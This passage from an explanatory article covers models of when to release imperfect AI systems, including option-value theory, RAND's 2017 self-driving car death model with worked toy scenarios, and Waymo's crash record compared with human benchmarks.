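# The Cost of Delaying Imperfect AI and the Value of Learning from Deployment: Quantitative Models from Self-Driving Cars to Frontier AI

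## The trade-off between waiting and learning by use

An AI system can do more good than harm on average and still have serious flaws. Its developer or a regulator then has to decide when people may start using it. Releasing it early brings both the benefits and the harms sooner. Delaying release to work on the flaws prevents some of the harms, but people miss the benefits in the meantime. Over the past decade, economists, policy researchers and philosophers have built quantitative models of this choice for self-driving cars and, more recently, general-purpose AI.

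Choosing when to release an AI system takes more than ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic because the release date affects what people know. Some flaws appear only once the public uses the system, while researchers can find others in a laboratory if they have enough time. Economists have given opposite advice about AI largely because they made different assumptions about where this knowledge comes from.

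### Costs, harms and two ways of learning

*Delay cost* is the benefit lost, in lives, years of life or money, because a system arrives later than it could have. In a model from the American policy institute RAND, summarised in its *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), self-driving cars that go on sale in 2020 and are slightly safer than human drivers save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while nearly perfect cars that go on sale in 2040 save 580,000. *Exposure harm* is the harm a still-flawed system does while people are using it. A car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver still causes about nine deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause ten.

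Whether those nine deaths count as a loss or as one life saved depends on the *counterfactual baseline*, meaning what would happen without the deployment. For cars the usual baseline is human driving, and more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The baseline can also change over time. If conventional cars become safer over the next twenty years, a self-driving car that is 10 percent safer than today's drivers may no longer be safer than a conventional car.

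*Learning from deployment* is knowledge about a system's harms, or improvement in its safety, that comes only from using it in the world. Self-driving cars, for example, encounter unusual junctions and bad weather by driving, and small test fleets with safety drivers gather that experience slowly. *Learning by waiting* is knowledge or safety progress that comes with time or laboratory research, whether or not anyone uses the system. For example, a forecast of Saturday's weather is more accurate on Friday than on Monday. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue that learning from deployment risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can scale back, while learning by waiting delays any benefits from the technology. The paper also allows for knowledge that requires both use and time, such as knowledge of a side effect that becomes visible only long after people adopt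 a product.

Learning can mean finding out how dangerous a system is or making it less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo concentrate on finding out, and add as an extension the possibility that waiting gives time for safety research or new laws. RAND's account of self-driving cars focuses on improvement, with the cars getting safer faster the more miles they travel. The *learning rate* is how fast risk, or uncertainty about risk, falls per unit of use, time or research. The unit matters as much as the number, because keeping cars off the road stops the improvement if their crash rate halves with every billion miles driven, but not if it halves with every five years of engineering.

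*Reversibility* is the degree to which people can undo a deployment and its harms once they find a problem. A company may be able to switch off a faulty driving program in every car overnight, but it cannot bring back anyone the program killed. Many cases fall in between. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual of cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming, which may grow back looking much the same but with a different ecology.

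### Option value

Economists worked out the connection between reversibility and waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied how uncertainty about environmental costs affects the case for an activity. In their two-period model, a landowner can preserve or develop a piece of land, but development is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

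Both found a bias in ordinary practice. An analyst who does not know what a forest will be worth in twenty years usually uses its expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible values, and then compares the options' totals. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even for a decision maker who is not averse to risk. This happens because the average leaves out the chance to change the decision later.

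The mathematics is short. Let X be the net value of going ahead in the second period, which nobody knows today, and let doing nothing be worth zero. A decision maker who will learn X before choosing can expect E[max(X, 0)], where E stands for the expected value: she goes ahead when X turns out positive and otherwise stays put. A decision maker who has to choose on today's information gets max(E[X], 0). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows from a standard theorem about averages, Jensen's inequality, that

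E[max(X, 0)] ≥ max(E[X], 0).

The difference between the two sides is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value because "option value" already referred to an older idea about risk aversion. Fisher also shows that it is formally the same quantity as the value of the option to postpone an investment in corporate finance theory, and he says explicitly that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns while waiting.

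Irreversible acts can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument was only that irreversibility lowers an act's benefits, which are then weighed against its costs as usual. The correction is not always large. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value did justify more conservation, but mattered considerably less than conventional questions such as how to price the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends the result to more kinds of problem than economists had generally recognised, but also finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

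### A two-year example

Suppose a city can run driverless shuttles for two years, but nobody knows whether the software works safely on icy roads. Compared with human drivers, the shuttles would save 10 lives a year if it does and cause 8 extra deaths a year if it doesn't. The city's *prior*, its degree of belief before any new evidence, is one half for each possibility. A year of service therefore saves an expected ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 life, and two years save 2, so an ordinary expected-benefit calculation supports launching at once.

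Now suppose the launch is permanent because the city would sell its buses to pay for it. Suppose also that tests on a track will settle the question about ice by the end of the first year, whether or not the city launches, so the city can learn by waiting. Launching now is still worth 2. If the city waits, it gains nothing in the first year and launches in the second only if the software has passed. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 10 = 5, which makes it the better choice.

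A city that forgot about the test track would have valued waiting at only 1, the worth of launching a year late on today's information. So the option value here is 5 − 1 = 4 lives. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a shadow tax on the irreversible act. Charge the launch 4 lives, and the forgetful city's comparison of 2 against 1 becomes −2 against 1, which gives the right decision. (The OECD chapter prefers to measure the gain over the best commitment available today, which would be 5 − 2 = 3.)

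Now suppose there is no test track, so only a winter of real service can expose the flaw. This is learning from deployment. A city that waits reaches the second year with the same even odds it started with, so waiting is worth 1. Launching is worth 2, so it is now the better choice. That 2 is the ordinary expected value of launching, with nothing added for learning, because the city has already sold its buses by the time it finds out about the ice and cannot act on the information.

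The knowledge becomes valuable if the city keeps its buses and can withdraw the shuttles. The first year is then worth 1. The second is worth 5 because the city continues the shuttles only if the winter went well, so launching is worth 6 in total.

| Expected lives saved over two years | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent launch, test track | 2 | 5 |
| Permanent launch, no test track | 2 | 1 |
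| Shuttles can be withdrawn, test track | 6 | 5 |
| Shuttles can be withdrawn, no test track | 6 | 1 |

Waiting is better only in the top row, where the launch is permanent and the city would gain the knowledge even without launching. In the third row, the city can withdraw after launching, so it has the same chance to reconsider as it would by waiting, without losing a year.

Learning by use can justify launching even a system that the city expects to do harm. If the toll on ice is 14 lives instead of 8, a year of service has an expected net loss of 2 lives. Without a test track, the city learns nothing while the buses stay in the depot, so it would never launch on today's information and waiting is worth nothing. Launching is worth −2 + 5 = 3 lives. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches a similar result for AI. The result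 is uncomfortable because, if the software fails, withdrawing the buses will not undo the 14 deaths.

### How much use it takes to learn

In 1984, A. Myrick Freeman and, separately, J. R. Miller and F. Lad pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions change if only development yields the information. Fisher and Hanemann agreed, but disputed how often this is the case. Oil companies do have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea bed. But most of the uncertainty in environmental decisions is about what development would destroy, and research can reduce it. A biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the land it grows on. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, used the release of genetically modified organisms to illustrate how the argument for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings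 new information. Research can reveal some of AI's flaws, while others emerge only through deployment, so whether the argument for waiting holds has to be settled by evidence about particular harms.

Fisher and Hanemann also replied that much depends on how much development it takes to learn. In the shuttle example with a toll of 8 lives, a permanent launch and no test track, the city could start with a tenth of its routes. If one winter on those routes reveals everything, the trial saves 0.1 lives on average in the first year. In the second year, the city either expands to all routes and saves 10 lives or must keep a small, bad service that loses 0.8, for an average of 4.6 lives saved. The total of 4.7 is much better than the result of either a full launch or waiting.

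Suppose instead that the chance of exposing the flaw equals the share of routes used, which is how Gans models the adoption of AI. A trial on a tenth of the routes then has a one-in-ten chance of exposing bad software. A winter without incident lowers the city's probability that the software is bad from a prior of 50 percent to a *posterior*, the belief after the evidence, of about 47 percent. Because the city learns so little from a year's service, the trial is worth about 1.5, less than launching everywhere. The best choice is to start with five eighths of the routes, for a value of about 2.6. The case for small trials therefore depends on their being informative, which is plausible for faults that show up on any street but much less so for rare ones.

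*Discounting* means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit now. At 5 percent a year, ten lives saved next year count as about nine and a half saved today. Discounting favors an early launch because the benefits of waiting come later, but it has to be severe to matter over a single year. With the permanent launch and the test track, the city should still wait unless it gives next year's lives less than a quarter of the weight of this year's.

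The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent chance over a year. The shuttle example assumes that the city survives its mistake and can use the lesson. Models of the most dangerous AI systems need a hazard rate because a system's first serious failure could also be the last, in which case learning from deployment helps only if that failure has not happened.

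### The models and their questions

RAND's 2017 model estimates how many lives a country loses by holding back self-driving cars until they are nearly perfect, and robotaxi services have since produced accident records that can be compared with its assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, and Gans work out how fast society should adopt AI while its harms are uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about those harms as time passes, while Gans assumes that it learns by using AI, and they reach different conclusions about delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo study what rule a regulator should set when the developer may know more than the regulator about the harm to others and care less about it.

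The remaining models deal with stakes that a road-safety model leaves out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when to launch an AI far beyond human ability if only the interests of people already alive count. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how a cap on the monthly hazard of catastrophe from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, conflicts with a limit on how long development may be delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines the least reversible case, open weights, which are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify. It compares what defenders and attackers each lose when the weights are withheld.

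## RAND's 2017 model of self-driving car deaths

In November 2017, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published a model that estimates how many people would die on American roads depending on when self-driving cars went on sale. Congress and the states were then debating how safe the cars had to be before anyone could buy one. Kalra and Groves thought this debate left out what happens after the cars are released. Self-driving cars that are barely safer than human drivers when they go on sale may be much safer fifteen years later, and by then far more people may be using them.

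### How the model counts deaths

The core of the model is a multiplication. Road deaths in a year equal the miles people travel by car times the average number of deaths per mile. Once some cars drive themselves, that average has to cover both kinds of driving:

deaths = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Here M is the total number of miles driven, s is the share of them that self-driving cars cover, h is the death rate per mile in human-driven cars, and a is the death rate per mile in self-driving cars. The model estimates deaths in each future year with and without self-driving cars. The difference is the number of lives saved or lost.

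According to RAND testimony, 35,092 people died on American roads in 2015, or 1.12 for every 100 million miles driven. If self-driving cars had covered a tenth of those miles and been 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would have saved 1 percent of those lives, about 350 people. If they had covered half the miles and been 90 percent safer, they would have saved 45 percent, or nearly 16,000. With total miles fixed, the proportion of lives saved is the self-driving cars' share of miles times their safety gain, so even very safe cars save few people while they cover a small share of miles.

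The user supplies every input to the formula in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). The counterfactual baseline, a future without self-driving cars, needs a growth rate for travel and a forecast of how the safety of conventional cars will change. The user also chooses when diffusion, the spread of self-driving cars through the market, starts and how far it goes, and enters how safe the cars are at release and how safe they become later. The remaining inputs are induced travel, the extra miles people cover because self-driving cars make travel easier, and upgradeability, which is whether cars already on the road receive later improvements or stay as safe as they were when sold.

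### Three release thresholds

*The Enemy of Good*, RAND's main report, uses the model to compare three rules for when companies can sell self-driving cars. The most permissive allows sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other two require them to be 75 percent and 90 percent safer.

Kalra and Groves compared the rules across 500 scenarios, each with its own assumptions about self-driving and conventional cars. According to results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), the 10 percent rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term, about 15 years. In the long term, about 30 years, it saved more in all of them, often by more than half a million. At best, the stricter rules nearly matched it, and only when the cars became safer quickly without being widely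 used, a combination that RAND considered implausible.

In the example RAND published for general readers, releasing self-driving cars in 2020 saves 1.1 million lives, and releasing them in 2040 saves 580,000. In both scenarios, demand for travel grows, and deaths would grow with it if there were no self-driving cars. Cars released in 2020 start out 10 percent safer than human drivers, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and cover 80 percent of all miles after 40 years. Cars released in 2040 are nearly perfect, so more buyers want them from the beginning and they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years. Even with this faster adoption, waiting until 2040 saves 520,000 fewer lives.

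The 500 scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so agreement among them does not make the result nearly certain. Kalra and Groves chose the ranges for the inputs, and running more scenarios would not show the effect of anything left out of the inputs, such as the chance that a government bans the cars after a terrible crash.

### Learning is an assumption

RAND's explanation of these results relies heavily on learning from deployment. RAND's 2016 commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* had already suggested that letting cars onto the road before they are quite ready might save more lives if early use speeds up their improvement.

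Kalra and Groves state in the documentation that the model does not predict "the rate of change in safety performance". Safety and diffusion are separate inputs, so a user can halve the number of self-driving cars on the road without changing their safety record. A model of learning from deployment would need a learning rate that lowers the death rate as self-driving miles accumulate, so that slower diffusion would also slow safety improvement.

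That is a reasonable design for a tool meant to explore hypotheses, but the 1.1 million figure is not evidence that early use makes cars safer. A user who already believes it does will enter a faster rate of improvement for the early release, and the model will calculate the effect on deaths from that assumption.

The choice of inputs therefore deserves scrutiny, especially because Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up he had co-founded, when the report came out. He had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this connection and says that neither he nor the companies influenced the work, which it paid for from gifts and its own income and had peer reviewed. Readers can enter their own numbers in RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017).

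### Separating learning from diffusion

Releasing self-driving cars earlier gives engineers more experience to learn from and the cars more time to spread. RAND's two published scenarios differ in both, so comparing them does not show how much each contributes to the 520,000 lives. A toy version of the model can show how to separate the two effects. Its round numbers are illustrative and are not RAND's results.

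Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads for the next 50 years if humans did all the driving, and total miles never change. Self-driving cars go on sale now, and their share of miles rises by two percentage points a year until it reaches 80 percent. They are 10 percent safer than human drivers at first and improve steadily to 90 percent safer over the first 15 years. Multiplying 40,000 by the cars' share of miles and their safety gain in each year, then adding up the 50 years, gives 840,000 lives saved. If the cars instead go on sale in year 20, already 90 percent safer, and take 30 years to reach 80 percent of miles, they save 432,000 lives.

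Early release would still save 736,000 lives even if engineers learned nothing from deployment. In this scenario, the cars go on sale today but remain only 10 percent safer than human drivers for 20 years. In year 20, laboratory research makes them 90 percent safer, as it would have without the early release, and every self-driving car on the road receives the new software.

| Toy policy | Safety gain over human drivers | Years to reach 80 percent of miles | Lives saved in 50 years |
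|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with learning from deployment | 10 percent, rising to 90 by year 15 | 40 | 840,000 |
| Release now, without learning from deployment | 10 percent until year 20, then 90 | 40 | 736,000 |
| Release in year 20 | 90 percent | 30 | 432,000 |

Releasing early saves 408,000 more lives than waiting. About three quarters of those lives, 304,000, are saved because the cars spread sooner, not because of learning from deployment. With early release, cars that can run the better software already cover 40 percent of all miles when it arrives in year 20, compared with none if sales start only then.

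The technology writer Brad Templeton made a similar argument a year after RAND's report, in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* (2018). He reasons that if self-driving cars go on sale a year later, they also saturate the market about a year later. He estimates that each year of delay would cause 10,000 to 20,000 more American deaths. The toy version gives about 20,000.

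Releasing the cars early could save more lives than waiting even if they were at first much more dangerous than human drivers. If nothing were learned from using them, early release would only break even with waiting if the cars were about 2.8 times as deadly as human drivers for the full 20 years. Over that time they would kill 288,000 more people than human drivers would have, and the lives saved later would just offset those deaths. The later savings are possible because no car crash, however bad, can prevent them, but models of catastrophic AI cannot make the same assumption about AI accidents.

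A government is unlikely to accept such a tradeoff, and many people would reject it on principle. One reader objected to Templeton that nobody may endanger a person without permission to save ten or a hundred others. Templeton answered that people already impose such risks for much less, such as when they drive to parties in bad weather, or when trucks kill about 4,000 people a year so that goods can arrive quickly. Neither persuaded the other. Models that only add up deaths assume Templeton's position, because they treat a pedestrian killed in year 3 as offset by a driver saved in year 45.

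The diffusion effect depends on whether the cars can be upgraded and, more strongly, on how fast people adopt them after a delay. If the cars cannot be upgraded and their owners replace them evenly over the 15 years after the better software arrives, early release without learning saves 640,000 lives instead of 736,000. Waiting would save more lives if nearly perfect cars could reach 80 percent of miles driven within about nine years of going on sale, instead of 30. Templeton considers adoption that fast unlikely, though he admits that nobody has been able to test this.

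The case against waiting also depends on research being slow when few cars are on the road. If laboratory research takes only five years to produce the safer car, waiting for it saves 864,000 lives, while releasing immediately without learning from deployment saves 856,000. RAND reported this near-tie for fast progress without widespread use.

The large totals all assume that the cars eventually become very safe. If they stay 10 percent safer than human drivers, releasing them now saves 96,000 lives over 50 years, about a ninth of the original figure.

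### An estimate without learning from deployment

A model published a year before RAND's finds that delay does large harm just by postponing the spread of self-driving cars. In September 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, suggested that it might need the power to approve self-driving cars before they went on sale. Thierer and Watney (2016) argued against this in *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, written on behalf of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University.

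The model starts from an S-shaped adoption curve that begins in 2017 and levels off after 30 years, when self-driving cars have 95 percent of the market. Regulation makes the curve less steep, so human drivers cover more miles in the meantime. A 5 percent slowdown leads to 15,500 additional deaths by the time the curve levels off, a 10 percent slowdown to 34,600 and a 25 percent slowdown to 112,400. With the 25 percent slowdown, adoption takes 40 years instead of 30.

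The cars start out twice as safe as human drivers and become ten times as safe by the end of the original 30 years. Thierer and Watney assume that this improvement happens over time, regardless of how many cars are in use. Elsewhere in the comment, they argue that these systems learn to be safer only through use on real roads, but the calculation does not depend on this claim. If slower adoption also slowed learning, their estimated death tolls would be higher.

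In another respect, the model overstates the harm of delay. It assumes the cars are twice as safe as human drivers from the first day, with or without government approval, so approval delays their release without making them safer. The model therefore omits the benefit of a regulator keeping a dangerous car off the market. Its numbers estimate only the harm from delay, which should be weighed against whatever harm from unsafe cars an approval process prevents.

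Thierer and Watney acknowledge that the size of the slowdown is a guess. They point out that certification by the aviation regulator, which NHTSA had mentioned as a possible model, usually takes three to five years and took eight for the Boeing 787. Some of their other assumptions are deliberately cautious. Travel grows by 2 percent a year, the death rate of human drivers stays at 1.106 per 100 million miles, and each self-driving car covers 1.5 times as many miles as a human driver would, which reduces the number of lives it saves.

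Thierer and Watney had little evidence that the cars begin twice as safe as human drivers. They took the figure from earlier research and supported it with Tesla's report of one American death in 222 million miles on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. At the human rate, about two and a half deaths would be expected over that distance. But a system exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none about 30 percent of the time, and human drivers were supervising Autopilot. Thierer and Watney called the figure unreliable because the sample was so small.

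### Safer cars and more driving

A lower death rate per mile does not guarantee fewer deaths, because total miles may rise. Geary and Danks point out in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* that advocates promise both safer travel and more of it. Blind and elderly people could travel alone, and commuters could work or sleep in the car instead of taking the train.

RAND's example assumes 3 trillion miles of travel a year and one death per 100 million miles, or 30,000 deaths a year. If self-driving cars cut the death rate by 10 percent and nothing else changes, they save 3,000 lives a year. If people also travel 20 percent more, deaths rise by 2,400 to 32,400. An increase in travel of about 11 percent is enough to cancel the gain. If the cars cut the death rate by 90 percent, travel would have to increase tenfold to cancel it.

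RAND's model has an input for induced travel, but Geary and Danks object that Kalra and Groves mostly emphasize futures in which total travel stays flat or falls. Suppose that in the toy version, self-driving cars cover 1.5 miles for every human-driven mile they replace, roughly what Thierer and Watney assumed. For a little over four years, the early cars cause more deaths than they prevent. Over 50 years, early release with learning still saves 780,000 lives, compared with 408,000 for waiting.

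Geary and Danks propose that regulators could require a larger safety advantage before approval, or knowingly accept some additional deaths for the sake of people who cannot drive. Regulators could also tie the size of the fleet to its safety record, for example by licensing another 10,000 cars for each percentage point of improvement. This licensing scheme fits the learning argument best, because it permits some early use and keeps exposure harm small until the cars have improved. But it would slow diffusion, which accounts for most of the lives saved in the toy version.

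The average human driver can also be the wrong comparison. The reader who argued with Templeton expected the first self-driving cars to be taxis and mostly replace taxi drivers, who are rarely drunk. According to figures in Geary and Danks, alcohol was responsible for more than 28 percent of road deaths in 2016. Without those deaths, the average rate would be at most 72 percent as high. A car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver would then be about a quarter more dangerous than the sober drivers it replaces.

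### Public backlash

Kalra and Groves's report closes by suggesting that a requirement somewhere between slightly safer than human drivers and nearly perfect may save the most lives, instead of simply recommending the 10 percent rule. This suggestion comes from a judgment about how the public would react to crashes, which the model leaves out, and not from the calculations. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash, even of a relatively safe car, could bring the industry to a halt, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". Groves warned that society may tolerate machines' mistakes less than people's, as Canadian Underwriter reported.

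In the toy version, suppose that a crash five years after an early release leads to a 20-year ban, after which 90-percent-safer cars return and take 30 years to reach 80 percent of miles driven. The early release would then save only about 303,000 lives. Even if waiting 20 years carried no risk of a ban, waiting would be the better choice only if the ban after an early release were more than 76 percent likely.

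A much smaller risk of a ban would justify a middle threshold. Suppose developers can use small test fleets to make the cars 50 percent safer than human drivers in five years, and the cars then go on sale, spread and improve at the same pace as in the original early release. Waiting those five years saves 717,000 lives, 123,000 fewer than releasing at once. It is still the better policy if releasing at once carries a more than 23 percent risk of a 20-year ban and waiting removes that risk.

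A middle threshold may not remove much of that risk, however. Cars that are 50 percent safer than human drivers travel only 1.8 times as far per death as cars that are 10 percent safer. If a single death is enough to set off a ban, the middle threshold mostly postpones the ban. It helps more if the public responds to how often the cars crash, or to whether a human driver would have avoided the crash.

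Fatal crashes had drawn different reactions by late 2018. Templeton notes that Uber shut down its whole testing program after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, while several deaths in Teslas running Autopilot did not seem to hurt Tesla's sales. He expected the strongest reaction when the victim was a bystander, particularly a child. Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026), in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, report that only 13 percent of American drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it and 61 percent would be afraid to, even though Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

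### No agreed test

All three of RAND's release rules depend on knowing when a car has become 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than a human driver. RAND conceded in 2017 that there was no accepted way to measure this before the cars were in wide use. Deaths are so rare per mile driven that test drives cannot quickly show how safe the cars are. The Congressional Research Service (March 2026) still found no consensus on how to evaluate automated vehicles or on how much safer they are.

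Under a 10 percent rule, a regulator would release cars it believes are 10 percent safer than human drivers. Suppose the regulator is wrong and the cars are 20 percent more dangerous. In the toy version without learning from deployment, if research fixes the cars in year 20, the mistake causes 48,000 extra deaths, and early release still does much better than waiting. If nobody ever finds the flaw or withdraws the cars, they kill 192,000 more people over the 50 years than human drivers would have.

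## What robotaxis on public roads have shown since

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year RAND's early-release scenario begins. Six years of driving now provide evidence on some of the model's assumptions about safety, learning, public reaction and diffusion.

### How many miles it takes to know

A year before RAND published its model, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of covering n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109 for a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are. That fleet has only a 5 percent chance of a clean record when

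(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that covers this distance without a death has therefore shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than establishing an upper bound on it. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20 percent needs 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

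Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it has now passed Kalra and Paddock's first distance and would need more than 40 more years to reach the second.

Passing 275 million miles doesn't complete the test, because the formula assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If a crash like that counts against Waymo, the human benchmark has to include every car involved in a fatal crash. Figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) put the human rate on ordinary streets in four urban areas at about 2.2 involved cars per 100 million miles. At that rate,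 human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of its fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles to judge how often they happen. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. Over the same distance, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time, and one or none about 2 percent of the time. The record suggests that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers but doesn't yet establish it.

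### Waymo's crash record

Crashes with injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo employees made the comparison below using federally required crash reports and methods they have published in peer-reviewed journals. It counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
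| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |

The top row has the largest difference but the least evidence. Waymo had three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, those counts are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. For all injuries, the range is narrower, about 79 to 85 percent, because Waymo had more of those crashes, about 182.

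The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. They would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 88, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In rear-end crashes, the other driver usually hits the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

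The journalist David Zipper argued in January 2026 that nobody yet knew whether self-driving cars were safer than human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, but it also quoted Henry Liu, an expert from Zipper's article, who said he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis. Six months later, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published something close to such an analysis. They read the companies' descriptions of 975 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent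 lower.

The results for some crash types and cities are much weaker. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists slightly more often per mile than human drivers did, but this estimate is based on three crashes and is consistent with anything from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In Austin, where Waymo had done very little driving, its overall crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate.

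The IIHS researchers still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and on companies for the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a problem with these descriptions after having a language model use them to decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven, apparently because it followed the companies' wording. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes. Even by this measure, self-driving cars were the striking vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were the one struck, whereas human drivers are in each position equally often.

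### Which human driver to compare with

The average driver on the same roads is the natural baseline for a model like RAND's, but that driver's crash rate depends on which roads and crashes are counted. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the third of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area without either adjustment.

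Correcting the IIHS rate for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9. Against that benchmark, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 90 percent. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer to cars that drive mostly downtown, but the choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of the estimated advantage.

A sober, attentive driver is a harder standard. Waymo has compared its software with such a driver in simulated collisions, but it cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol, distraction and fatigue to at most about 54 percent of fatal crashes. As a rough bound, if removing those drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower.

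Waymo's safety advantage is only slightly smaller when its robotaxis are compared with newer cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, injury claims were 92 percent less frequent for the robotaxis than for all human drivers, and 90 percent less frequent than for people driving models from 2018 to 2021.

Robotaxis compete with taxis, so they could also be compared with professional drivers. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The estimate depended on three Waymo crashes, none of them in New York. The researchers have since retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026).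 In the current version of *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans calls Waymo's record encouraging but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo replies that no public data would support such a comparison across a wide range of crashes.

Empty cars complicate all these comparisons. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbags fire in empty Waymos too, and Waymo's crashes that set off airbags are also 82 percent less frequent.

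Empty driving also matters for induced travel. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles in the state without a passenger. If half of all its miles were empty, its injury rate per mile with a passenger would be about 1.3 per million, 64 percent below the human rate per vehicle mile. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so a comparison with them would be more favorable to Waymo.

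### Do the cars get safer as they drive more?

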